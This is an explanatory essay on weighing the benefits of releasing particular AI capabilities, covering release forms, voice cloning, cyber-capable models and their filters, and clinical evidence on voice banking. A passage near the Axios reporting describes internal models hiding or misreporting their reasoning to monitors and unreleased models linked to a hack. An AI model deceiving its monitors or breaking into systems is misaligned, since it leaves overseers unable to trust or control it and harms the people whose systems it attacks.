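# Assessing Whether Claimed Benefits Justify Releasing a Specific AI Capability

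## What a release decision covers

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who outside the company may use a model's capability, in what form, and from what date. The decision may cover a whole model or a single feature, such as a tool that copies a voice from a short recording, a video generator, or a program that finds security holes in software. When announcing a release, the developer usually claims that its benefits will outweigh its harms.

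### Models, products and capabilities

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs such as text, images or sound into outputs. Developers train it on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behavior by hand. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds. A frontier model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, so few face decisions about releasing frontier models.

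Most people use AI models only through products, which combine one or more models with an interface, content filters, web access and other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window and other features. A capability is narrower than a model or a product. It is something either can do that a person can name and test, such as cloning a voice from a short clip.

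A developer can withhold a model's capability from the product built on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its launch report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes an example. GPT-4o could take in and produce speech, and it could imitate a voice from a short clip. In testing, it occasionally answered users in their own voices without being asked to. OpenAI judged that open use of this ability could feed fraud and false information, a concern it already had about Voice Engine, its earlier speech tool. It therefore allowed only preset voices, made with actors, in ChatGPT. A separate program, a classifier, checked the output as the model produced it and ended the conversation if the speaker did not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, and about 4 in 100 of its alarms in English were false.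 The public still got nearly everything else GPT-4o could do with speech.

### From internal use to open weights

Public argument about release often shrinks to "open versus closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced that pair with six levels, after looking at how developers had released generative systems from 2018 to 2022. Toward the open end, outsiders can study and audit a system more thoroughly, and its developer has less control over what people do with it. Five forms cover most decisions about a single capability:

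- Internal use: only the developer's own staff can run the model. Google announced its image generator Imagen in 2022 but at first kept the model to itself.
- Chosen partners: the developer picks a small group. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, with broad access to follow, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026).
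- Structured access: people use the model through a service the developer controls, often under conditions, and never receive the model itself. OpenAI offered its 2020 language model GPT-3 to approved users this way.
- Public product: anyone who signs up can use it, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the trained weights for download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025.

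Internal use is where every model starts. It does not yet count as a release, because nobody outside the developer has the capability.

The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can offer limited use of the tool while keeping the file. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. OpenAI, for instance, sorted applications of GPT-3 into generally safe ones (extracting keywords from a passage), forbidden ones (spam) and ones it would judge case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model or building their own version of it.

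Publishing a model with a piece missing is a poor way to prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the chatbot's full capability. Shevlane concludes more generally that no level of disclosure of practical know-how allows only the good uses.

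The forms of release overlap. ChatGPT is a public product, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can apply both sets of controls to it. A developer can also widen access in steps, which is called a staged release, and stop or change course between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms.

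A capability can also be available without most people being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model whose weights Meta had published, took at least eight specialized chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Simple interfaces, by contrast, let more people use a capability. The paper cites apps that put a simple interface on an image generator. People, including minors, have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent. Anyone judging a release has to consider price, hardware and interface as well as the formal terms.

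### What a developer can take back

Access through the developer's servers is largely reversible. The developer can close an account, tighten the rules or switch a capability off for everyone, and a fix reaches all users at once. Shevlane considers this important because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change as other tools appear around it.

A release that can be reversed can still cause harm. A fake recording, for example, stays in circulation after the service that produced it has closed. Developers can also lose control of a capability if partners share passwords or users train an imitation on a model's outputs. In 2022 Stability AI set out to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

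Releasing open weights cannot in practice be undone. Sites that host models can take down a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, change it and pass it on. Microsoft ran into this with a speech generator that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. The project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published the model on August 25, 2025, and announced on September 5 that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". By then somebody had already saved the code and the models and posted the copy on PyPI (2025), a public library of software for the Python programming language. VibeVoice was not a frontier model. One version had about 1.5 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model that needed $200,000 of chips,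 so hardware was much less of a barrier.

A developer in doubt has a good reason to begin with a service it controls, because it can publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. This reason is not decisive, because open weights let people adapt a model to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines and look for flaws that the developer missed, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A service is less useful for these purposes.

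Keeping the model in one company's hands also lets that company decide who gets it. Shevlane takes this complaint seriously but doubts that open publication answers it, because people with their own copies can use the model freely but have no say in how others use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) repeats the complaint, describing both Solaiman's gradient and structured access as decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access. This description is a little unfair to Shevlane, who had suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. In practice, developers do not always decide alone. The US government asked for the restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), and some developers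 have partly limited their own discretion through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards or a halt.

### Benefit claims, counterfactuals and dual use

A benefit claim is a statement that releasing a capability will cause a particular good for particular people. "AI will transform medicine" does not qualify, since it names neither a capability nor any patients. OpenAI came closer when it told developers that its custom voices let organizations "connect with customers in their unique brand voice". This identifies who gains (companies with a brand) and what they gain (a recognizable sound), so a reader could check it. The benefit is fairly small, and it does not support the separate claim that the same technology could let people who are losing their speech to illness keep speaking in their own voice, which might well be true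 but needs its own evidence.

Judging what a release causes requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release, including what other tools would have supplied. A company that could not clone a voice with OpenAI's service could use a stock voice or go to a competitor. xAI lets customers in most of the United States upload a sample and start using the copy at once, and Google's *Voice replication* service offers developers much the same. If a rival's tool does nearly the same job for the same people, one more release adds little benefit. It may also add little marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The counterfactual has to apply to both benefits and harms, so a developer should not credit its release with every good use while excusing the bad ones because criminals could have gone elsewhere.

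A capability is dual-use if people can use it either to protect or to harm. Software that finds security holes, for example, helps both maintainers who want to close them and intruders who want to get in. Shevlane adds that AI is dual-use at a second level, because people can modify a system designed only for good purposes to serve bad ones. How much this matters depends on the form of release. Users of a service can change only what the developer lets them change, whereas anyone with the weights and some skill can retrain the model. Almost everything a general-purpose model does is dual-use to some degree, so a release decision can't rest on that label alone and depends on who is likely to use the capability and for what.

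### Two questions about voice cloning

A release decision covers whether to make a particular capability available to a particular group of people at a particular time. This is narrower than the question of whether AI is worth it, which concerns the entire technology and everyone it affects over decades. A person can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction.

A person's view of a specific AI release can differ from their view of AI in general. Someone who expects AI to do more good than any earlier invention may still object to letting anonymous strangers copy any voice from half a minute of audio, because a swindler could take the audio from a video that somebody's daughter posted online and then phone her parents using her voice. Someone who thinks the whole AI industry is a mistake may still want a speech clinic to be able to copy the voice of a patient who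 has asked for it and will soon be unable to talk. The two cases differ in who holds the tool and whether the speaker agreed.

Companies that sell AI already make separate release decisions by feature, customer and place. OpenAI lets every customer of its developer service create a new voice from a written description without a consent recording. Its *Text to speech* guide limits copying a real person's voice to eligible customers, who must supply a sample and a separate recording of the speaker reading a consent phrase. The French outlet Actu Alt Plus reported in *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) that Google's models can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio, except in the European Economic Area, where customers can still design a new voice. xAI offers voice cloning only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

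Such limits show that a developer can withhold one feature from some people or in some places while still selling the rest. This is a problem for the package argument, the view that AI's benefits and harms come together, so nobody can refuse one capability without losing the others. The limits don't prove that anyone carefully weighed benefit against harm. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, for example, and fear of lawsuits may be enough to explain that exception. Limits can also change over time. In 2024 OpenAI kept voice cloning out of ChatGPT, and by 2026 it was offering the capability to selected business customers with proof of consent.

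Answering the narrower question takes six steps. The reviewer first separates the capability from the model and the product around it, then tests the claimed benefit, then estimates the harm that the release would add. Fourth, the reviewer weighs the benefit against the harm, usually with much uncertainty about both. The fifth step is to ask whether another capability, such as a defense against the harm, should come first. The sixth is to decide who gets access, and when.

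## Separating one capability from the rest of AI progress

A defender of the package argument can accept that companies already withhold single features but object that doing so has a hidden downside, because something valuable depends on the feature. This objection has technical, financial and social versions. In the technical version, skills arise together in training, so a model that writes code well will also be good at breaking into computers. In the financial version, popular products pay for research, so a company that gives up a video app also gives up some scientific work. In the social version, people adapt only to technology they can use, so withholding a capability leaves them unprepared for it.

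All three imply that withholding the capability would prevent or delay some good. A reviewer can therefore ask of each whether the promised benefit would still arrive without the capability, and how much later. To find out, the reviewer names the benefit, traces how the capability would produce it, looks for other routes to the same result and estimates the delay those routes would involve. Withholding one product rarely prevents a distant benefit altogether, so the loss is usually the delay. If a cure came in 2034 instead of 2033, for example, patients would go without it for another year, which could mean many deaths.

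### Skills that arise together in training

The best-known evidence for the technical version comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown security holes in software and write exploits, programs that use those holes to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and the same improvements made the model better at patching holes. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced one 181 times.

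Some outsiders doubt this account. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspected that the skills came mainly from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on security tasks. If that is right, Anthropic could have left out much of the hacking ability. People outside the company can't check either explanation directly.

Claude Opus 5, a later model that Anthropic released in July 2026, provides a better test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company deliberately avoided training either Opus 5 or the previous version, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Any improvement between the two should therefore come from general ability. The figures below are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for these tests. Mythos 5 is the stronger successor to Mythos Preview.

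| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of about 830 open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets among these where it took full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

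Without any security training, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 did. It was far better at exploiting them than Opus 4.8, but well behind Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending the network.

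The technical version is therefore largely right about training. A developer that wants the best possible coding model can't count on avoiding hacking ability by leaving security exercises out of training. The remaining gap in exploitation doesn't disprove this, because Mythos 5 may be more capable overall.

This evidence doesn't establish that a developer has to offer every skill a model has. When Opus 5 went on sale, ordinary customers could use it to write software and look for flaws in source code, while Anthropic's filters blocked requests to write exploits. Most customers therefore got better coding help without delay. The filters also blocked some legitimate requests by mistake, but this was a smaller loss for those customers than a delay would have been.

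### Products that pay for science

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, with an app for watching the results. Critics asked why a company seeking enormous sums for AI that might help treat cancer was building a competitor to TikTok. Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment* quotes the reply that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that October: "We do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science". Altman added that it was nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He also recalled that people had asked what ChatGPT was for when it appeared in 2022.

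The comparison with ChatGPT is the best part of the case. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled that after GPT-3 the company needed far more money to keep building larger models, and that it is hard to pay for billion-dollar models as pure science. OpenAI looked for a business and eventually found a very large one. In *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*, some former employees made a similar argument, that ChatGPT helps to fund research and spread the technology.

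Sora may not have done the same. Altman said only that he hoped it would make money, and video takes a lot of computing power. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said that OpenAI almost always gives research priority on its chips, but sometimes takes some away temporarily when a new feature goes viral. A popular app can therefore slow research in the short run, even if its revenue funds more research later.

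Altman told a16z that Sora also had a research purpose, because work on video could lead to better "world models", or representations of how physical surroundings behave. He expected these to matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. But researchers can train and study a video model without giving the public an app, so the app itself would have to contribute something more, such as lessons from how people used it. Altman said ChatGPT had provided such lessons.

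To establish the financial link, a developer would have to show how much the product earned after computing and moderation costs, how much of that went to research, and whether investors or other products would have replaced the money. Even a real contribution may speed up research only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video app supplied 2% of a laboratory's research budget, that nobody would have replaced the money, and that the pace of research was proportional to spending. Without the app, a result five years away would arrive about five weeks late. The delay would be shorter still if the last few percent of spending produces less progress than the first.

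More fundamentally, the argument applies equally well to any profitable product, since a dollar from a video app buys the same research as a dollar from a bookkeeping tool. If the benefit is the research, a developer should prefer the product that raises the money with the least harm, and the argument gives no reason to think that product is a generator of realistic fake video. OpenAI later closed Sora, which suggests that it did not consider the app essential to its research.

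### Adapting by using

Altman has also long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing early and adjusting the rules in response to observed use. Fortune (2024) reported his view that early releases let companies like OpenAI learn from society what people want from the technology. In the a16z interview, he applied the idea to Sora, saying that "society and technology have to co-evolve" and "You can't just drop the thing at the end." He argued that video models would soon be able to fake anyone, so people needed some early experience of what was coming.

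He had some evidence. He said OpenAI had talked about AGI for years, but people either didn't believe it or didn't care until ChatGPT came out. Another example is fuzzers, security programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find holes. Attackers did, but fuzzers also became a standard part of defense.

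Still, different people need different things to adapt to a capability. Most of the public needs to know that a convincing video may be fake, and a television report with a few examples can teach them that without giving them the tool. The people who build defenses usually need the tool itself, but they are a much smaller group. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, without releasing it to the public, so that they could begin fixing important software before similar models became widely available.

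A developer can't learn everything from a few hundred testers, because millions of users will find purposes and abuses that the testers never think of. Some rules will be better as a result. This is a good reason to widen access at some point, preferably through a service the developer can still change, but a weaker reason to start by releasing to everyone. The social version of the argument also assumes that the capability is coming soon whatever the developer does. If the release itself speeds up the spread of fake video, people get their warning earlier but have less time to act on it.

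### Where a developer can make the cut

A developer can separate out a capability at several stages between gathering data and serving customers. Intervening early can prevent the model from learning the skill, but may also remove useful knowledge. Intervening later preserves more of the benefit but leaves the skill in the model, so safety depends entirely on the controls around it.

Developers can first separate out a capability when they choose the training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences from across the living world. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examined an attack in which an outsider gives Evo 2 the opening of a sequence and tries to make it produce the rest. Leaving a virus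 out of the training data blocks at least this route to misuse, because the model can't have memorized the virus's sequence.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the data exclusion on a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained the model further on the missing kinds of virus and checked whether it got better at modeling viral sequences. They also measured how well it could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of a virus, partly by reading its internal activity. In some cases the extra training quickly restored the missing capabilities, and simple probes of internal activity found relevant information even in the original model. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it when anyone can download the weights. It should work better for a model offered only through a service.

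Developers can also try to limit a capability during training. ITPro reported that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" security skills in Opus 4.7, its first release after the limited launch of Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi interpreted the published results as showing that the model was better than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal to it on security. This suggests that a developer can hold one skill roughly constant while others improve, at least for a while, though the results for Opus 5 suggest that this gets harder as general ability grows.

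A developer can also separate a capability at the product level. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and security, and gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. When a Fable 5 user asked a blocked question, the Claude chatbot passed it to the older Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests.

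Anthropic restricted Opus 5 more narrowly. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, the version customers run, because attackers often have only that version. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate model examines whatever the probe flags and decides whether to stop the exchange. Anthropic expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. However, the model can still write exploits, and a user who gets around the filters or a thief who takes the weights could use that ability.

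A developer can also release a capability to some users and not others. Anthropic lets approved security professionals apply for a version of Opus 5 with fewer blocks, and businesses can request permission for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points.

Usage limits are the last option, and how well they work depends on the capability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during a search of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A cap on runs would seriously slow such a search, but it would slow defenders just as much, and attackers might get around it with extra accounts. A cap would do very little to prevent voice-cloning scams, since a scammer may need only one copy of one voice.

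### Keeping the strongest models inside

By late 2026 some people inside the leading companies had begun to doubt that any of these cuts would be enough for their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on a debate at the two companies for the news site Axios. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. One proposal was to use new frontier models only inside the companies. Outsiders might then get narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills did not name the sources, so it is hard to judge how widely staff share these views.

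A developer can deliver some of a capability's benefits by using it internally, without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. But people outside the company have to wait for someone inside to take an interest in their problems, which could take a long time. Releasing narrower products would shorten the wait. However, the Opus 5 results suggest that a product sold only for writing business software might still run on a model that can break into computers, so the product's limits would come from the filters and contracts around the model.

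An Anthropic spokesperson raised a more basic objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Recent events support this. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Researchers also described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Restricting a model to staff prevents outsiders from misusing it through a product but doesn't help staff control it.

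Not training the next model would avoid its new risks, but would also give up any good it might have done. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safeguards. If that is right, the benefits of such models do come with the harms, and the package argument becomes a reason not to build them.

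## Testing a claimed benefit

After separating a capability from the model and product around it, a reviewer tests the developer's claims about how it will help people. This is often difficult because announcements describe the benefit too vaguely for any result to count against it.

### From a slogan to a claim that could fail

The claim that "voice cloning gives people back their voices" is too vague to test. A developer has to specify who benefits, by how much, by when, through which steps, and compared with which alternative. For example, the claim might be that, among people who lose their speech to surgery, those with a cloned copy of their own voice will, after six months, hold at least 20% more conversations per week than those with a standard synthetic voice. The figures are invented, but a clinic could check such a claim and find it false.

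Reviewers can easily forget to compare a capability with what people already use, and that comparison changes the answer a great deal. People who can't speak can already type into a communication aid, a device or app that reads their words aloud in a stock voice. A reviewer who compares a cloned voice with silence will credit it with everything the communication aid already does. Compared with the stock voice, the clone's only added benefit is that it sounds like the patient, which may matter enormously to the patient and the family but is different from being able to communicate at all.

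People can drop out at any step between the release and the benefit. If there are four steps and 70% of people get through each, only about 24% reach the end. Excellent results at one step, such as a very convincing copy of a voice, may therefore be weak evidence of the overall benefit. Reviewers should look for the step where the most people drop out, since the new capability may do nothing to improve it.

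### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The capability works at least once | Whether it works for ordinary users, and whether they need it |
| User survey | What users think it does for them | Whether they are right, and what happens to everyone else |
| Usage data | How many people use it, and how often | Whether using it does them any good |
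| Willingness to pay, or to accept money for giving it up | How much users value it | Costs to other people, and often which feature users value |
| Controlled trial | Whether it caused a difference from the alternative | Whether the trial measured something that matters |
| Measured outcome | Whether the promised good happened | Whether the capability caused it, unless there is a comparison |

The table lists kinds of evidence roughly from weak to strong, although the last two serve different purposes and a reviewer would ideally have both. For example, a count of serious software flaws fixed through early access measures an outcome, but some maintainers would have fixed those flaws anyway. Altman's proposed test for Sora, whether most users would feel better off after six months, relied on users' opinions.

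Whether a trial shows a benefit can also depend on what the researchers measure. *Outcomes of an App-Based Intervention to Target Naming* reports a randomized trial of VoiceAdapt, an app for people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke. Participants rated their communication-related quality of life slightly higher after using it. Their overall quality of life did not improve, and neither they nor their partners reported significantly better everyday communication. A developer that accurately quoted only the first result would still mislead people.

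Researchers can run trials like this for AI products. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that randomized trials, natural experiments and large surveys now cover AI in customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. A developer is very unlikely to have trial results for a capability it has just finished, but it can run a small trial before a wide release.

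### Time saved and money's worth

Developers often quote numbers from surveys, and a good survey can also show what limits a benefit. Suppose scientists said in a survey that AI saved them several hours a week, but many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Those answers would suggest that AI had sped up the early stages of research and moved the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

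If the claimed benefit is that AI saves scientists time, such a survey would be fairly good evidence, though people are not always good at estimating their own time savings. If the claim is that AI speeds up discovery, saving time is only the first step, and testing the claim would require counting the tested results. A growing backlog of untested ideas wouldn't disprove it, because a laboratory can run more experiments than before and still have more ideas waiting to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

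A tool that helps individual scientists may also fail to help science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify research that relied on AI, and found that AI tools increased individual scientists' impact but narrowed the range of topics studied across science. A survey that asks scientists only about their own work would miss this loss.

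Economists have tried to put a dollar figure on AI's benefits to its users by estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much the average user would need to be paid.

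In a March 2026 survey with 1,908 usable responses, users valued generative AI at an average of $124.50 a month. Across about 115 million adult users, this gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four leading companies. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth came from additional users.

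The valuations behind the average are very uneven. In March 2026, half of users said they would give up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published total. The total rightly includes people who depend heavily on AI, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500, but it is a poor guide to what AI is worth to a typical user. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up AI.

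The survey's main weakness for a decision about one capability is that its question covered every AI tool at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do offer some hints about single features and products. About 36% of respondents used AI for multimedia, but that use had no statistically significant link to a higher valuation. People who used several AI products also didn't value AI significantly more, which may mean that the products are close substitutes. If so, most users would lose little if one of them were withdrawn.

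The surplus also leaves out effects on other people, as the researchers acknowledge. A swindler who earned money with a cloned voice would demand a high price to give it up, and the survey would count that as a benefit but omit the victim's loss. To value voice cloning properly, researchers would have to ask its legitimate users how much money they would accept to lose only that feature, and estimate the harm to others separately.

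### From a cloned voice to restored speech

The most sympathetic case for voice cloning is that it could help people who are about to lose their speech. Some have motor neurone disease (MND, called ALS in the United States), which gradually disables the muscles. Others have cancer of the tongue or larynx and will lose much or all of their speech in a single operation. They benefit only if someone offers them cloning in time, they make a usable recording, they accept the resulting voice and use it, and their lives go better than they would have with a stock voice.

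Many patients are never offered voice banking, which means recording a voice in advance to build a synthetic copy. *Voice Banking for Individuals living with MND* (Judge and Hayton, 2022) reviewed records from 2018 and 2019 for 62 people with MND in Sheffield, England, a city with a dedicated voice banking service. Thirty-six of the records did not mention voice banking, though some therapists may have raised it without writing it down. Sixteen people started the process and 15 finished; the other person's illness advanced too fast. Quicker software might have helped that person, and perhaps some of the seven who declined. Telling patients about voice banking earlier could have reached many more people without any new AI.

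Short-sample cloning makes the clearest difference at the recording stage. The Sheffield service's system needed 1,600 recorded sentences, which took patients 7 to 65 weeks to record, with an average of 20. Cancer patients have had trouble with long recordings too. Repova and colleagues considered 61 patients who were due to have the larynx removed (*Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System*). They judged 31 unsuitable because of poor voice quality or trouble cooperating, and only 18 of the other 30 completed recordings.

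Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, tried a much shorter method at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru, India. Before tongue surgery, 34 patients each recorded roughly 30 to 60 seconds of talking about themselves on an iPhone. Eight of the recordings weren't good enough. For each of the other 26, software on a hospital computer produced a voice in about half an hour. Patients may have only hours or days between enrolling and surgery, so a process that takes weeks would come too late.

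The new method's advantage is somewhat smaller than the Sheffield figures suggest. *Voice banking*, guidance from the UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists that appears to date from around 2020, already described systems that needed only an hour or two of recording. Going from two hours to one minute helps people who are tired, ill or about to have surgery, but matters less to someone with months to prepare.

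Dange and colleagues used three speaker-recognition programs to test how closely each cloned voice matched the patient's original recording. The clones generally scored within the range of variation in the patient's own speech, and above the scores for comparisons between different patients.

The patients' own reactions were more mixed. At their first follow-up after surgery, they listened to the clone and rated it on a five-point scale. They gave it about 4.5 for identity, or how well they recognized the voice as theirs. The 26 scores for emotional acceptance, which covers comfort and freedom from distress, averaged only about 2.5, and just two were above the midpoint. Relatives were generally more positive. Hearing a lost voice so soon after an operation may be painful, and patients may get used to it, but the researchers asked only once. They also wrote the questionnaire themselves and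 had not yet validated it.

Some users may not want a closer likeness. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), the usual tests compare a synthetic voice with an original, which makes little sense for users who never spoke or who don't want to sound as they did. Ratings by strangers are also limited. *A large scale comparison of two voice synthesis techniques* collected 831 listeners' reactions to custom voices for two people with ALS, but those reactions can't show how the two people fared with their new voices.

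In Sheffield, six of the 15 people who had finished voice banking were using their personalized voice on a communication aid. The other nine could still talk well enough without one. So everyone who needed their personalized voice was using it, which is encouraging, even with only six people. Another 16 people in the records used a stock voice. Both groups still had to type or select their words. RCSLT warns that a personalized voice doesn't make this any faster or let the user switch to an angry or sarcastic tone. "Restored speech" is therefore too strong a description of a cloned voice, which restores only the sound of a particular person speaking.

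The evidence is weakest on the last step, whether patients do better with a cloned voice than with a stock one. RCSLT found no research on the value of personalized voices in everyday communication and no quantitative comparison with standard ones. Six years later, Dange and colleagues did not measure communication or quality of life either, and wrote that future studies would have to establish any clinical benefit. The Australian and New Zealand clinical trials registry (ANZCTR) lists a study of people with MND who banked their voices, but it is observational and includes only 15 patients.

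Testimony is mixed. Barry and El-Wahsh (2025), in *Banking on My Voice*, describe how Barry, a film director with MND, regained his earlier voice with tools such as the commercial voice cloner ElevenLabs, an experience they call restorative. But Stephen Hawking used a generic synthesizer for 30 years and came to regard its sound as his own voice (*The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*). In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a study of communication-aid users who don't use voice cloning, most participants rated their current voice as functionally adequate, though a majority found it hard to personalize. Many of them may never have had another voice, so their answers may not apply to people who are losing one.

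Narrower tools could provide some of the same benefits. With message banking, patients record phrases such as "I love you", or their own laughter, and play them back later. This requires no cloning and keeps the real emotion, but patients can say only what they have recorded. *A Voice Conversion System from Electrolarynx Speech to Preoperative Patient's Speech* (Nishio, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns speech made with an electrolarynx, a buzzing device held against the neck, into the patient's earlier voice, and evaluates it with one patient.

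Another option is an app that reads the patient's lips. *Utility of a Novel Mobile Lip‐Reading Application for Patients After Total Laryngectomy* (Fassler, Krishnapura and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such app, tested with 16 people in hospital after removal of the larynx, returned the right phrase on the first attempt 43% of the time. None of these tools fully replaces a cloned voice that can say anything.

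A developer can also limit who can use a tool instead of limiting what it does. The Bengaluru hospital made its voice clones offline, with patients' written consent, and no recording left its systems. A patient can therefore get this benefit without a public website where anyone can upload anybody's voice. However, the hospital relied on IndicF5, an open-source speech model, partly because a standard English model did not preserve Indian accents well enough, so open publication contributed to the benefit. A company could license a cloning model to hospitals instead, but it might overlook smaller hospitals and less profitable languages.

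OpenAI's requirement that the speaker read out a consent phrase would suit a patient who can still speak before surgery. But it would exclude someone who can no longer talk and whose only recording is an old home video, unless the company accepted other proof, such as a clinic's confirmation.

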